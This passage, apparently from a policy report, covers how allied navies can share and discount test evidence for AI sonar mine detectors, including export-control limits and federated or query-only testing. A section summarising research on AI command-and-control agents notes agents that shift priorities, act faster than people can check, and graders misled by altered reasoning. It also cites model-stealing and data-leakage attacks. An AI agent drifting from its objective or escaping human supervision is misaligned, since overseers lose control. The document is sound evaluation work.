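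The choice of model made an even clearer difference on land. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on camera images of replica landmines lying on the ground in Italy, then tested them on images from the United States. All 35 lost accuracy. Five sizes of YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, fell from an average of 0.875 to 0.429, while a slower detector, RF-DETR-Large, fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. The two had scored about the same on the Italian images, so an ally with only those results would have had no reason to choose the slower one.

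In the same study, the American labels in the original version of the data had the two types of mine swapped. The team's YOLOv8 detectors, which were trained on corrected data, had an average score of 0.105 against those labels. Correcting the labels raised the score to 0.382 without any change to the detectors or their output. Partners therefore need to compare labelling rules before they blame a poor result on the model or the terrain.

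Models that analyze aerial and satellite images have similar problems. In *A large-scale climate-aware satellite image dataset for domain adaptive land-cover semantic segmentation* (2026), models that mapped land cover well in one climate zone failed badly in others. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that detectors lose accuracy in new regions and that existing test collections cannot separate the causes. The type of target can matter as much as the place. One sonar detector in *SCTD 3.0* (2026) scored 0.981 on cones that resonate but 0.423 on spheres.

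A model can, however, be adapted to a different sonar. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a model that learned general features of side-scan sonar from pictures of natural seabed, with no man-made structures. After researchers adapted it to pick out shipwrecks in Lake Huron in images from a different sonar, it outperformed models trained fully on the shipwreck images. The adaptation still required labelled pictures of wrecks, so a navy that borrowed such a model would need some labelled images of its own.

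Local retraining may also help less than it seems to. The model in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) recognises individual ships by their sound. After researchers retrained it on eight ships recorded by a second network of underwater microphones, it got better at recognising those eight, but not at recognising seven others from the same network. The test was small, but it suggests that a navy should not judge a retrained mine model only on the dummy mines used to retrain it.

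### What pooled trials can hide

These losses cause trouble when partners pool their trials. The calculation that required at least 59 mines to show a detection rate of 0.95 also gives a bound on the failure rate for a given number of trials. After *n* independent trials without a miss, the 95 per cent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 2.95 per cent for 100 trials and 0.99 per cent for 300.

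Suppose that four navies pool 300 trials, all of them successful, and that navy C supplied only 10. The pooled data bound the failure rate at 0.99 per cent, but navy C's data alone can only bound it at 26 per cent. If the model actually misses 5 per cent of mines in navy C's waters, there is still a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance that all 10 of navy C's trials succeed and the problem goes unseen.

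The pooled figure correctly bounds the average failure rate over the mix of waters in the trials. If the model never fails outside navy C's waters, that average is only about 0.17 per cent. But navy C's ships sail in those waters, where the model misses one mine in 20. Powarzyński and colleagues reported their two missions separately, partly because the much larger mission B would have dominated a combined score. Allies could likewise report results separately for each navy and each type of seabed.

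The formula also assumes independent trials, and sonar pictures often aren't independent. The Polish development data has 6,178 labelled appearances of mines, all from the same three dummies. If a model misses a half-buried cylinder in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next. A standard correction in survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pictures of each object and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the 300 trials consist of 10 pictures each of 30 mines, and *r* is 0.5, they count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.99 to 5.3 per cent. A partner therefore needs to know how many separate mines the testers used, as well as how many pictures they took.

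### How much a partner's trial should count

Navy C could count each of its partners' 290 trials as a fraction of a local trial, since ignoring them would waste most of the evidence. At one fifth, the 290 trials count as 58. Adding navy C's own 10 gives 68 effective trials and a bound of about 4.3 per cent. The bound would be 1.9 per cent at one half and 7.4 per cent at one tenth. Medical statisticians use a similar method, called a power prior, to borrow data from earlier clinical trials.

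The formula cannot show which fraction is right, and the discounted bound is a valid 95 per cent bound only if the discount is sound. If the true failure rate in navy C's waters is 5 per cent, there is still a 60 per cent chance that its own trials all succeed, and the navy would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 4.3 per cent.

A navy can justify a discount by measuring how much the failure rate varies from place to place. Suppose the rate averages *μ* across waters, with a standard deviation of *s*. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, even unlimited trials elsewhere are worth only about *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*s*² − 1 local ones. With an average of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, that is about 59 trials, so counting 290 partner trials as 58 would be reasonable. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it is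 only about 11, so Navy C should count each partner trial as about one twenty-sixth of its own, and its bound would be around 13 per cent.

The partners could estimate this spread by running earlier versions of the model on images from each navy and comparing the failure rates, but the estimate would be poor with only four navies. The Polish results suggest that the partners should start by assuming a large spread, since performance varied greatly between missions with the same sonar model and dummies.

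If Navy C knows the conditions of each trial, it can weight the trials separately, which is better than applying a single discount to all of them. If 60 of the 290 took place over rock like its own, with the same sonar, it might count those almost in full and the trials over sand hardly at all. It should choose the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to pick weights that give an acceptable answer.

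Navy C should also decide in advance what would make it drop the partners' evidence. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of two or more misses in 10 local trials would be about 0.4 per cent. Two misses would therefore be strong evidence that the partners' results don't apply in navy C's waters, and it would be a mistake to average them with 290 successes from elsewhere.

Even heavily discounted evidence from partners reduces the number of local trials needed. Navy C would need 99 trials of its own, all without a failure, to show that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. If it can count each of the partners' trials as one fifth of its own, it needs only 41.

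### When evidence expires

These calculations apply to one version of the model, and retraining produces a new version. The National Academies committee warns that new data can make a model worse if the data is corrupt or an enemy has tampered with it, which is another reason to repeat the old tests after every update.

Retraining makes the old scores obsolete, but the test images keep most of their value. Partners that have them can run the old and new versions on the same 300 images and study where the results differ. If the new version misses mines that the old one found, partners can discover this without another trip to sea. Allies therefore have a good reason to share test sets as well as test reports.

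The test images eventually become less useful, because each time developers see the scores and adjust the model, they fit it a little more closely to that test. The partners should therefore keep some images from the developers and add new ones regularly.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a new type of mine | Test images and methods | All earlier detection tests, false-alarm counts, and new tests on the new mine |
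| New sonar, or new settings for turning echoes into pictures | Test methods | Detection and false-alarm tests on pictures from the new equipment |
| New waters | Results for the old waters | Local trials, including checks that the model fails safely outside its scope |
| New alarm threshold | Stored model outputs, which testers can score again | Detection rates, false-alarm counts and trials with crews |
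| New crews or a new display | Scores of the model alone | Trials with crews |

Evidence can also expire even if the software hasn't changed, because an enemy may lay a different mine or a storm may rearrange the seabed. Monitoring software can flag incoming pictures that no longer resemble the old ones. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared several such tools. Those that examined pictures in batches generally detected shifts better, but were slower, than those that judged each picture separately. The slower tools may be fast enough for mine hunting when a navy analyses the pictures after the drone returns. An alert shows only that the pictures have changed, so someone still has to test whether the model works well on them.

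A fixed expiry date is therefore a crude way to decide when a partner should stop relying on a test. Richard and colleagues recommend defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. In the mine-hunting partnership, the navy that retrains the model could be required to tell the others at once and say which results no longer apply. A quarterly summary would come too late if a supplier can update a model in days.

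### Testing the crew along with the model

A mine model's score changes once people use it. A session at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul discussed how to test humans and machines as teams. The written account, *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), argues that the system under test should include the operators. It points out that a model with 95 per cent reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90 per cent if users struggle to correct the more reliable model's mistakes.

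Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the model flags 95 of 100 mines. One crew dismisses 1 per cent of the correct alarms but spots 40 per cent of the mines the model missed, so crew and model together find about 96. A crew from another navy dismisses 8 per cent of the correct alarms and spots only 10 per cent of the missed mines, so it finds about 88. With a weaker model that flags only 90, the first crew would still find about 93, more than the second crew finds with the better model.

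Crews may differ like this because of their training, their workload or how much they have learned to trust the machine. False alarms probably widen the differences. On mission A in the Polish study, all five detectors found every appearance of the cylinder at the threshold the team used for comparison. But in the pictures that contained a dummy mine, at most 3 in 100 of their cylinder alarms were correct. A tired crew might start to dismiss these alarms without looking, even if a patient crew would check every one.

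Helmer and colleagues note that many plans rely on a human to fix the machine's errors, but the people responsible generally don't test whether this works. They also often overlook the chance that the human will override a correct answer. Both are hard to test because a model can process thousands of pictures, while most trials can recruit tens of participants at best. Ten operators who each judge 30 pictures do not provide 300 independent trials, since an operator who trusts the model too much will tend to repeat the same mistake. Simulated operators would help, but nobody can validate them yet.

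A navy that accepts all of a partner's model scores therefore still needs a trial with its own crews. It can save money by borrowing the partner's scenarios, pictures and methods of measurement. Boardman, who works at the British defence laboratory Dstl, told the session that testing must be repeated when the context of use changes, possibly quickly and in the theatre of operations. This would apply to a navy that lends its drones to an ally's crew in a crisis.

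### Evidence about AI agents

The mine model stays the same between updates, but an AI agent may change. Richard and colleagues give the fullest account of how this affects test evidence. They study agents for command and control, which is how commanders direct their forces. They drew 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined what each practice assumed about the system being tested. They used a dozen expert interviews to help put the findings in context.

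The first two columns below summarise the eight assumptions and how agents weaken them. The third explains what each means for an ally that receives the test results.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it | Consequence for an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | An agent makes its own plans, so similar requests can lead to very different actions | The ally's tasks may fall outside the tested classes even if they look similar |
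| Testers can specify the inputs | An agent chooses sources as it runs | The ally's databases will feed it different material |
| The agent's connections are fixed | Its set of tools and helper agents can grow after certification | Connecting the ally's own systems may require new tests |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small variations build up | The ally needs results from many runs, with their spread |
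| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version | Two forces with the same version may have agents that behave differently |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold | The ally has to judge the new priorities against its own commander's intent |
| Tested parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents act on one another's output, so faults can appear only when they work together | Approval of each part does not amount to approval of the whole |
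| A human can supervise the system | Agents are opaque, change over time and may act faster than people can check | The ally's own staff must show that they can supervise it |

According to the paper, the weak part of an agent's assurance case is the argument that connects its test results to its behaviour in service. An agent can pass every required test and still give little reason to expect that it will behave the same way in use. In a coalition example, a country's system joins a shared network of agents and brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. As soon as it joins, the certified list of the network's connections is out of date.

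The paper finds no support in the public record for broad claims about how a whole system will behave. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature. Three limit what the agent may do: it has a defined role in a defined setting, reviewers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent takes them. Three concern change over time and would require testers to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause and correct it in time for the mission. The other four cover groups of agents. Testers would have to establish confidence in the assembled group, observe the messages between its agents, trace failures to their source and detect behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

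A state might claim, for example, that an agent can plan supply convoys in one region using four named databases, and that no order goes out without an officer's approval, rather than claim that the agent is safe for use in a headquarters. The approval rule is probably the easiest part to pass to an ally. If software blocks every unapproved order, the rule holds whatever the agent has read or remembered, provided the ally has not added a way around the check. A claim about the quality of the plans depends much more on the ally's data and needs more local testing.

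Measuring quality is difficult even for one state. The paper cites research in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers therefore need to repeat each task many times and report how much the results vary. They can use another AI model to grade the runs, but that model needs testing as well. In one experiment the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The paper recommends such graders for exploration and for sorting cases, but considers them less suitable for certification.

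None of the ten claims covers human supervision. Testing supervision would require experiments with people, and the paper argues that testers must know how stable the agent is before they can judge whether operators trust it too much or too little. Another limit is that the paper infers from how agents and tests work that the eight assumptions weaken, without testing any military agent. Secret programmes may already have better methods, and many of the proposed remedies have never been tried in command and control. Still, the point about memory hardly needs an experiment, since agents keep memories so that past work will influence what they do next.

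Two allies could therefore install identical agents on the same day and need separate evidence a month later. One remedy in the paper is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. Each ally could do this with its own inputs. If the frozen copy and the working agent start to give different answers, the ally has reason to stop relying on the original tests, even if the version number has not changed.

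## Sharing data, models and test results under secrecy rules

To decide how much its partners' trials should count, navy C has to know which sonars they used, what the seabed was like and how many separate mines they laid. For its own trials, it needs the model, or at least a way to run images through it. Military secrecy, export controls, company ownership and the fear of exposing a weakness can all hinder sharing, and they affect some items much more than others.

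| Item | What navy C could do with it | What usually blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | Run every new version of the model on them and study the misses | Secrecy, because pictures can give away survey routes, sonar quality and the mines a navy has studied |
| Labels | Find out whether a poor score comes from the model or from the labelling | Secrecy, and sometimes the rights of the company that did the labelling |
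| Weights (the model's parameters) | Run, attack and retrain the model without the owner's help | Export controls and company ownership |
| Query access | Measure the model on its own pictures | The owner's fear that someone will copy the model |
| Training records | See which waters the training covered, and whether any test images slipped into it | Secrecy and company ownership |
| Known failures | Avoid the seabeds and mine types that defeat the model | Fear that an enemy or a commercial rival will see them |

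The list of known failures is probably the hardest to get, because an enemy who learned that the model misses half-buried cylinders on gravel would know which mine to lay and where. The owner can still share a less detailed version. With a warning such as "not for use over gravel", navy C would know where to test first, but not which mines the model misses or how often.

Secrecy rules become harder to work with as more states join the group. A state that receives secret information normally promises not to pass it on without the consent of the state that produced it. If a report combines trials from four navies, all four have to agree before a fifth can read it, and a single secret picture makes the whole document secret. Testers can put the detection counts for each seabed in a short document and the pictures in a separate annex, which makes the counts easier to share if their security officers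 accept a lower classification for them.

### Data exchange annexes and contractors' rights

Two defence ministries that already have a research agreement can add a data exchange annex to it. The annex covers one subject, such as recognising mines in sonar images. It typically names the offices that may exchange information, sets the highest classification of information they may share and limits how each side may use what it receives. Officials still have to approve each release, but they don't have to renegotiate the terms. An annex covers information only, so joint trials and loans of equipment need a separate arrangement. Stanley-Lockman suggested using existing test agreements to find out how willing and able allies are to exchange the data that AI testing needs.

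A ministry can share only what it has the right to share, and with AI a company often holds that right. American defence procurement rules base the government's rights mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it generally gets unlimited rights and can give the software or data to an ally. If the company shared the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which also allow transfers to allied governments. If the company paid for everything, the government can use the software or data but mostly can't pass them on. It may show a foreign government privately funded technical data for evaluation, but the rules have no such exception for privately funded software.

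A supplier building a mine-detection model might start with an image model that it developed at its own expense, then retrain it on navy pictures labelled by a subcontractor. Even if two ministries then signed an annex and cleared every picture for release, the supplier could still refuse to share the model's weights. Sharing test scores may also be restricted, since some commercial software licences forbid customers to disclose benchmark results, a practice that database companies began in the 1980s.

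The best time to fix this is before the navy signs the contract, while suppliers are still competing for it. The navy could ask for the right to let named allies test every version and read the results. That right should cost much less than buying the weights, and it covers most of what navy C needs.

### What the AUKUS exemption frees

Even if the navies and the supplier agree, they may need an export licence. The U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control military goods, software, technical data and services such as technical advice. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange most of these without a licence. The U.S. State Department published the final version of the exemption on 30 December 2025 in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

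To qualify, a transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries. Everyone involved must be a national government body, an American company registered with the State Department, or an Authorized User, meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted. The transfer's value must be below the level at which the department has to notify Congress, and the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List. Secret items can qualify, but the usual security rules still apply.

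The list matters a great deal for mine hunting. In December 2025 the list, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* of the Code of Federal Regulations, still excluded a category of underwater listening and sonar equipment, along with directly related technical data and services. It excludes this equipment even when it is unclassified, whereas for some radar and electronic-warfare equipment it excludes only classified items. The category, as defined in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, includes sonar arrays that can process echoes in real time and that detect and classify mines, if they meet any one of three technical tests. One test is a bandwidth, or range of sound frequencies, of more than 10 kilohertz.

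The 10-kilohertz bandwidth limit is easy to exceed. The finest detail that a sonar can separate along its beam is about *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 metres per second, and *B* is the bandwidth. At 10 kilohertz this is 7.5 centimetres. Many mine-hunting sonars exceed the limit because they resolve finer detail than this to find mines that may be only half a metre across. A drone that only records echoes for later analysis might fall outside the definition.

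On a plain reading, many mine-hunting sonars need a licence even between AUKUS partners. The weights of a model built for such a sonar probably do too, since ITAR counts software directly related to a military item as technical data. It is less clear whether images of the seabed need one, and a cautious company would ask before sending them. If the US Navy sends the material itself, it may be able to use an older exemption for exports by or for the American government. The main obstacle would then be the Navy's own decision about which secrets to disclose.

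A supplier may still need a licence even if the data stays hidden. One company asked the State Department about a case in which Australia hires an American firm to advise on classified Australian electronics, and the firm exports no hardware, software or data. The department replied that classified services directly related to equipment on the excluded list fall outside the exemption. An American supplier that tests a model for navy C on its own servers should therefore check whether it is providing a controlled service.

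### How the exemption has worked

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. The U.S. State Department compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with the excluded list, and found that the list would have excluded about 18 per cent of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, while the law allows 30 or 45 days depending on the type. The 18 per cent is an average over all kinds of military trade, so it is a poor guide to mine hunting, where the list could exclude almost all of a project from the exemption.

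Sixteen days is quick for an arms licence but slow for a model that a supplier can update in days. A single licence or agreement can cover a programme of work, so the partners should ask for one that includes later versions of the model.

Some companies seem to apply for licences they don't need. On 18 February 2026, American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging industry to use the exemptions instead of "defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The letters didn't change the law. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the vast majority of American defence trade with Australia takes another route, government-to-government sales. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) that it was not changing that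 process for Australia or Britain.

Industry groups want a shorter list. In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025), the researcher Corben complained that the controls still affect whether an Australian technician "is even allowed to look at that technology". In the final rule, the State Department rejected requests to narrow particular entries but committed to reviewing the list every year for the first five years. Australia and Britain keep their own excluded lists, and the department expects the three lists will never match perfectly. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* also raises the risks that a partner could be suspended from the arrangement and that Australia's new controls could reproduce the problems of the American ones.

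The exemption helps the Dutch navy least. It does not cover any transaction that includes someone outside the approved group. Australia needs American authorisation to send the Netherlands anything it builds from technical data received under the exemption. One commenter proposed an open licence covering NATO and Five Eyes partners for AUKUS work, and the State Department declined.

The final rule added a separate exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces on site, which can apply outside their territory. It covers only equipment originally exported under a licence or other approval, and contractors must be working with the forces they support. It could help a British technician repair a licensed sonar on an Australian ship in the Gulf, for example, but it doesn't give general permission for joint trials there.

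### Testing by query

Navy C mainly wants to know how the model performs in its own waters. To find out, it needs pictures from those waters and a way to run the model on them, but it doesn't need to see anyone else's data. In query-only testing, it submits the pictures and receives the model's answers, while the owner keeps the weights and training data.

The method works well for the mine model. Query access is all navy C needs to run the 59-mine test for a 95 per cent detection rate in its own waters. Most of the cost is in laying and surveying the mines. However, navy C can't see why the model misses a mine, and it will find it harder to search for rare failures because the most efficient searches use the weights.

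Query access carries risks for both sides. If the owner runs the model on its own servers, it sees navy C's seabed data. If it sends navy C a sealed computer with the model inside, someone might break the seal. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a user can copy some simple models almost perfectly just by querying them. Large image models are harder to copy, but an owner might still limit the number of queries or return only "mine" or "no mine" instead of a confidence score.

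Withholding the confidence scores would hurt navy C more than limiting it to a few thousand queries. With the scores, it can use a single run to work out detection and false-alarm rates for any alarm threshold, not just the one the owner chose. Navy C should also ask for a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can later confirm that it received the model it tested.

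### A withheld test set

The owner of a secret set of pictures can also run a partner's model on it and return only the scores, so the partner never sees the pictures. But the partner has to trust the labels, and the American landmine pictures with swapped labels show that this trust can be badly misplaced. An outside reviewer whom both sides trust could check a sample of the labels.

A British test set, however large, is weak evidence of how well the model will work in navy C's waters. Navy C would do better to build its own set of test pictures, withhold it from the developer, and run each new version of the model on it. The developer would have to release a working copy of each version, but navy C could retest the model after every update without going back to sea.

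Navy C should limit how often and how precisely it reports scores, to keep the developer from gradually fitting the model to the test. With 300 separate mines and a true detection rate of 95 per cent, the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so rounding it to the nearest point loses almost no useful information.

### Synthetic data

A partner that can't release real sonar pictures may be able to release artificial ones, made with a simulator or an image generator. Navy C could use them to vary the burial depth, viewing angle or type of mine far more widely than it could at sea. The real survey routes and mine collections stay hidden, unless an image generator reproduces pictures it was trained on. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), recovered near-copies of training pictures from image generators,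 so the owner should check the artificial pictures for such copies before release.

Synthetic pictures are easy to produce once someone has built and validated the simulator, but they are more useful for finding a model's possible weaknesses than for showing that it works. If the model misses a realistic artificial mine, navy C has something to investigate, whereas finding 1,000 of them is mostly evidence about the simulator. Synthetic data can help navy C decide where to lay its dummy mines, but it can't replace testing with them.

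### Federated learning and federated testing

In federated learning, partners train a model together without pooling their pictures. A coordinator sends each navy the current model. Each navy trains it on its own pictures and sends back the parameter changes. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out a new version. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

Navies that train a shared model without pooling their data have to exchange a manageable amount of data. A model with 100 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes. If four navies each download and upload it 100 times, they move 320 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting each participant do more training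 between exchanges. When the participants' data differ a lot, as data from four seabeds would, training may need more rounds or produce a worse model than pooled data would. Security approval is likely to delay navies more than moving the data. If clearing each exchange takes a day, 100 rounds take more than three months.

The pictures don't stay completely hidden either. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from the kind of update that participants send. Software can hide individual updates by revealing only their sum, but this gives weak protection in a small group. If three of the four navies pool their updates, they can subtract them from the sum and recover the fourth navy's. Adding random noise helps, but it reduces the model's accuracy most when each partner has few pictures.

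Federated learning might give navy C a better model, but navy C would still have to test it. The navies can use the same arrangement for testing. Each navy runs the same version of the model on its own pictures and reports the sonar used, the type of seabed, the number of separate mines and the number of misses. This takes one pass through the pictures rather than the hundreds needed for training, and only a few rows of numbers leave each country.

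Those rows are very useful, because counting each partner trial as one fifth of a trial would cut the number navy C has to run itself from 99 to 41. The four navies should probably start by exchanging these counts, even if they can agree on nothing else.

### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment keeps the data in one place and brings the model to it. The partner works on the owner's computers, can't download the data, and takes out only what the owner allows, such as scores or a trained model. The owner has to pay for the computers and for people to check what the partner takes out.

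With ordinary servers, one side still has to trust whoever runs them. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the data while working on it, so that the operator can't read it, and produces a signed record of which program is running. Navy C could supply its pictures and the developer could supply the weights without either seeing the other's. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed typical language model queries on Nvidia chips by less than 7 per cent. The figure may differ for a mine model, but security is probably a bigger objection than speed. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors, and a security authority may refuse to rely on them for secret data. A guarded room with an isolated computer does much the same job, but people have to be sent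 there to use it.

NATO is moving towards shared access without central storage. Its digital strategy of January 2026 calls for "federated data spaces", in which allies can find and use one another's data under common labels and access controls while each state keeps control of its own. The strategy is advisory for member states until they join a shared network for NATO operations, when it becomes mandatory. Mine-hunting navies could use common labels well before then, because navy C can't compare its partners' counts if each navy defines a mine-like object differently.

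### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine uses a secure environment on a large scale. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, January 2026) described this environment, the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms. In March, Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that the government was opening its data to allies. Their main access is through a different platform, Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's combat management system.

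Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026 and offered the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies in return, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. In September, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to submit proposals, especially for systems that keep working when an enemy jams communications or satellite navigation. Companies can't download the data, and Ukraine removes identifying details and releases it after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting.

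Foreign developers also have to give Ukraine's armed forces licences for the software they build with the data, according to iPress' *Україна відкриває союзникам доступ до бойових даних для розробки зброї зі ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report from November 2026. About 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform by then. It runs on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine, and developers train their models on isolated computers. Requiring licences is a good answer to free riding because Ukraine can exclude anyone who doesn't contribute, and it receives software it can use at the front.

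Denmark joined on 18 November 2026. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes an agreement that lets the Danish Defence AI Centre train, adjust and evaluate models on the platform and use the results in its own defence systems. Danish companies and research institutions may join later. The two defence ministers also signed a letter of intent to develop AI together and set up a working group.

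Ukrainian data is also available outside Avengers Labs. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of drone footage to train AI for drones. Livingstone notes that Ukraine had previously shared training data with allies but had not given a foreign government access to the platform.

There is little public evidence of how well the resulting models work. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The head of one company told the New York Times that fewer than 5 per cent of its model's detections in training were false. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to field a model. A model that rarely reports a target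 can have very few false alarms, so a buyer also needs the rate of missed targets from the same test.

Denmark can use the platform to learn how a model performs on Ukrainian battlefields, which is more realistic evidence than most European test ranges can provide. The model may perform differently on a Danish coast or against equipment Russia introduced after the latest data release. Since Denmark has no direct access to the frames, it should ask who checks the labels and whether Ukraine reserves some frames for evaluation and bars developers from training on them. Denmark could then run the trained model on its own pictures at home, where Ukraine's secrecy rules would not restrict the test.

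## Testing systems from several countries together

A test in Denmark would show how well a model interprets Danish images. In an operation, the same model might run on a British drone, send its alarms over a NATO network and feed an American planning tool. Each of these systems could pass tests on its own and still fail when connected to the others. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) pointed out that no unifying framework existed for testing groups of autonomous systems, and that it was unclear how to combine test plans for the parts into a plan for the whole.

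### How working systems fail together

The simplest failures come from data formats. One navy's software might write a mine's latitude of 54 degrees 30 minutes as 54.30, and a partner's software might read this as 54.30 degrees. The partner's chart then shows the mine 12 nautical miles from its real position. Someone will probably notice an error that large. Mismatched labels are harder to spot. If one navy files old anchors under "mine-like" and another files them under "other", the combined chart looks normal even though it labels the same kind of object in two ways.

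The same confidence score can also mean different things in different waters. Suppose developers test a model where one object in ten is a mine, and find that 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9 are mines. For those objects, the sonar picture raises the odds of a mine from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. In a partner's waters, where one object in a hundred is a mine, the same picture would still score 0.9, but it would raise the odds from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of 45 per cent. A headquarters that ranked alarms from both places by score would send its divers to many of the wrong objects first.

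Errors can grow as they pass from one system to another. Suppose a ship's software detects a sound that raises its estimate of the probability of a nearby submarine from 10 to 50 per cent. It reports the contact to an ally, whose software adds it to its own records and sends it back. If the ship's software counts the returned report as a second sighting, its estimate rises to 90 per cent, although no sensor has detected anything new. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI agents, in which an error seems more credible each time an agent relays it. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. For sonar contacts, the remedy is to attach the original sensor and time to every report, so that software can identify its own sighting when it returns.

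Two planning tools can each produce a sensible plan, and the plans can still conflict. A British tool might schedule mine-hunting drones to search a channel at dawn, while an American tool sends a tanker through then because its data lists the channel as clear. Richard and colleagues give an example in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and each plan relies on different troop positions and timings. Testing the agents one at a time can't reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to catch many such conflicts in coordination meetings, so a headquarters that automates those meetings loses that check.

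It may also be unclear who can stop a partner's system. The test director can halt everything in a national trial, but in a coalition, a Dutch officer who sees an Australian drone heading for a diver may have to ask an Australian officer to stop it. If the drone moves at 2 metres per second and the request takes five minutes, the drone travels another 600 metres. The partners should agree in advance who may stop what, then measure how long a stop takes in a trial with the real crews and radios.

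### The Tornado shot down in 2003

Stanley-Lockman divides interoperability into technical, human and procedural sides, and all three failed in an accident in March 2003. An American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot classified targets automatically, though with programmed criteria rather than a trained model, and its crew had to decide quickly whether to accept its classification.

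The technical failure was in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio challenge from the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the battery sent the challenge and got no response. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working.

The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery's rules of engagement, which set out when it could fire, were also not robust enough. The crew followed those rules, so better discipline would not have saved the aircraft.

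FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained, had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Separate tests of the radar and the aircraft could easily have missed this combination. A useful joint test would have sent a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed towards a battery with an inexperienced crew.

Partners still shoot down one another's aircraft. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down, but CENTCOM did not confirm this. Neither account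 mentions AI, and the investigation was still under way.

### Nine tests instead of 81

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose Australia, Britain and the United States each offer a dataset of labelled sonar images, an algorithm for retraining models, a starting model and a drone, and want to mix these freely, much as they have swapped models on drones in flight under AUKUS. Each of the four parts can come from any of the three countries, so there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations.

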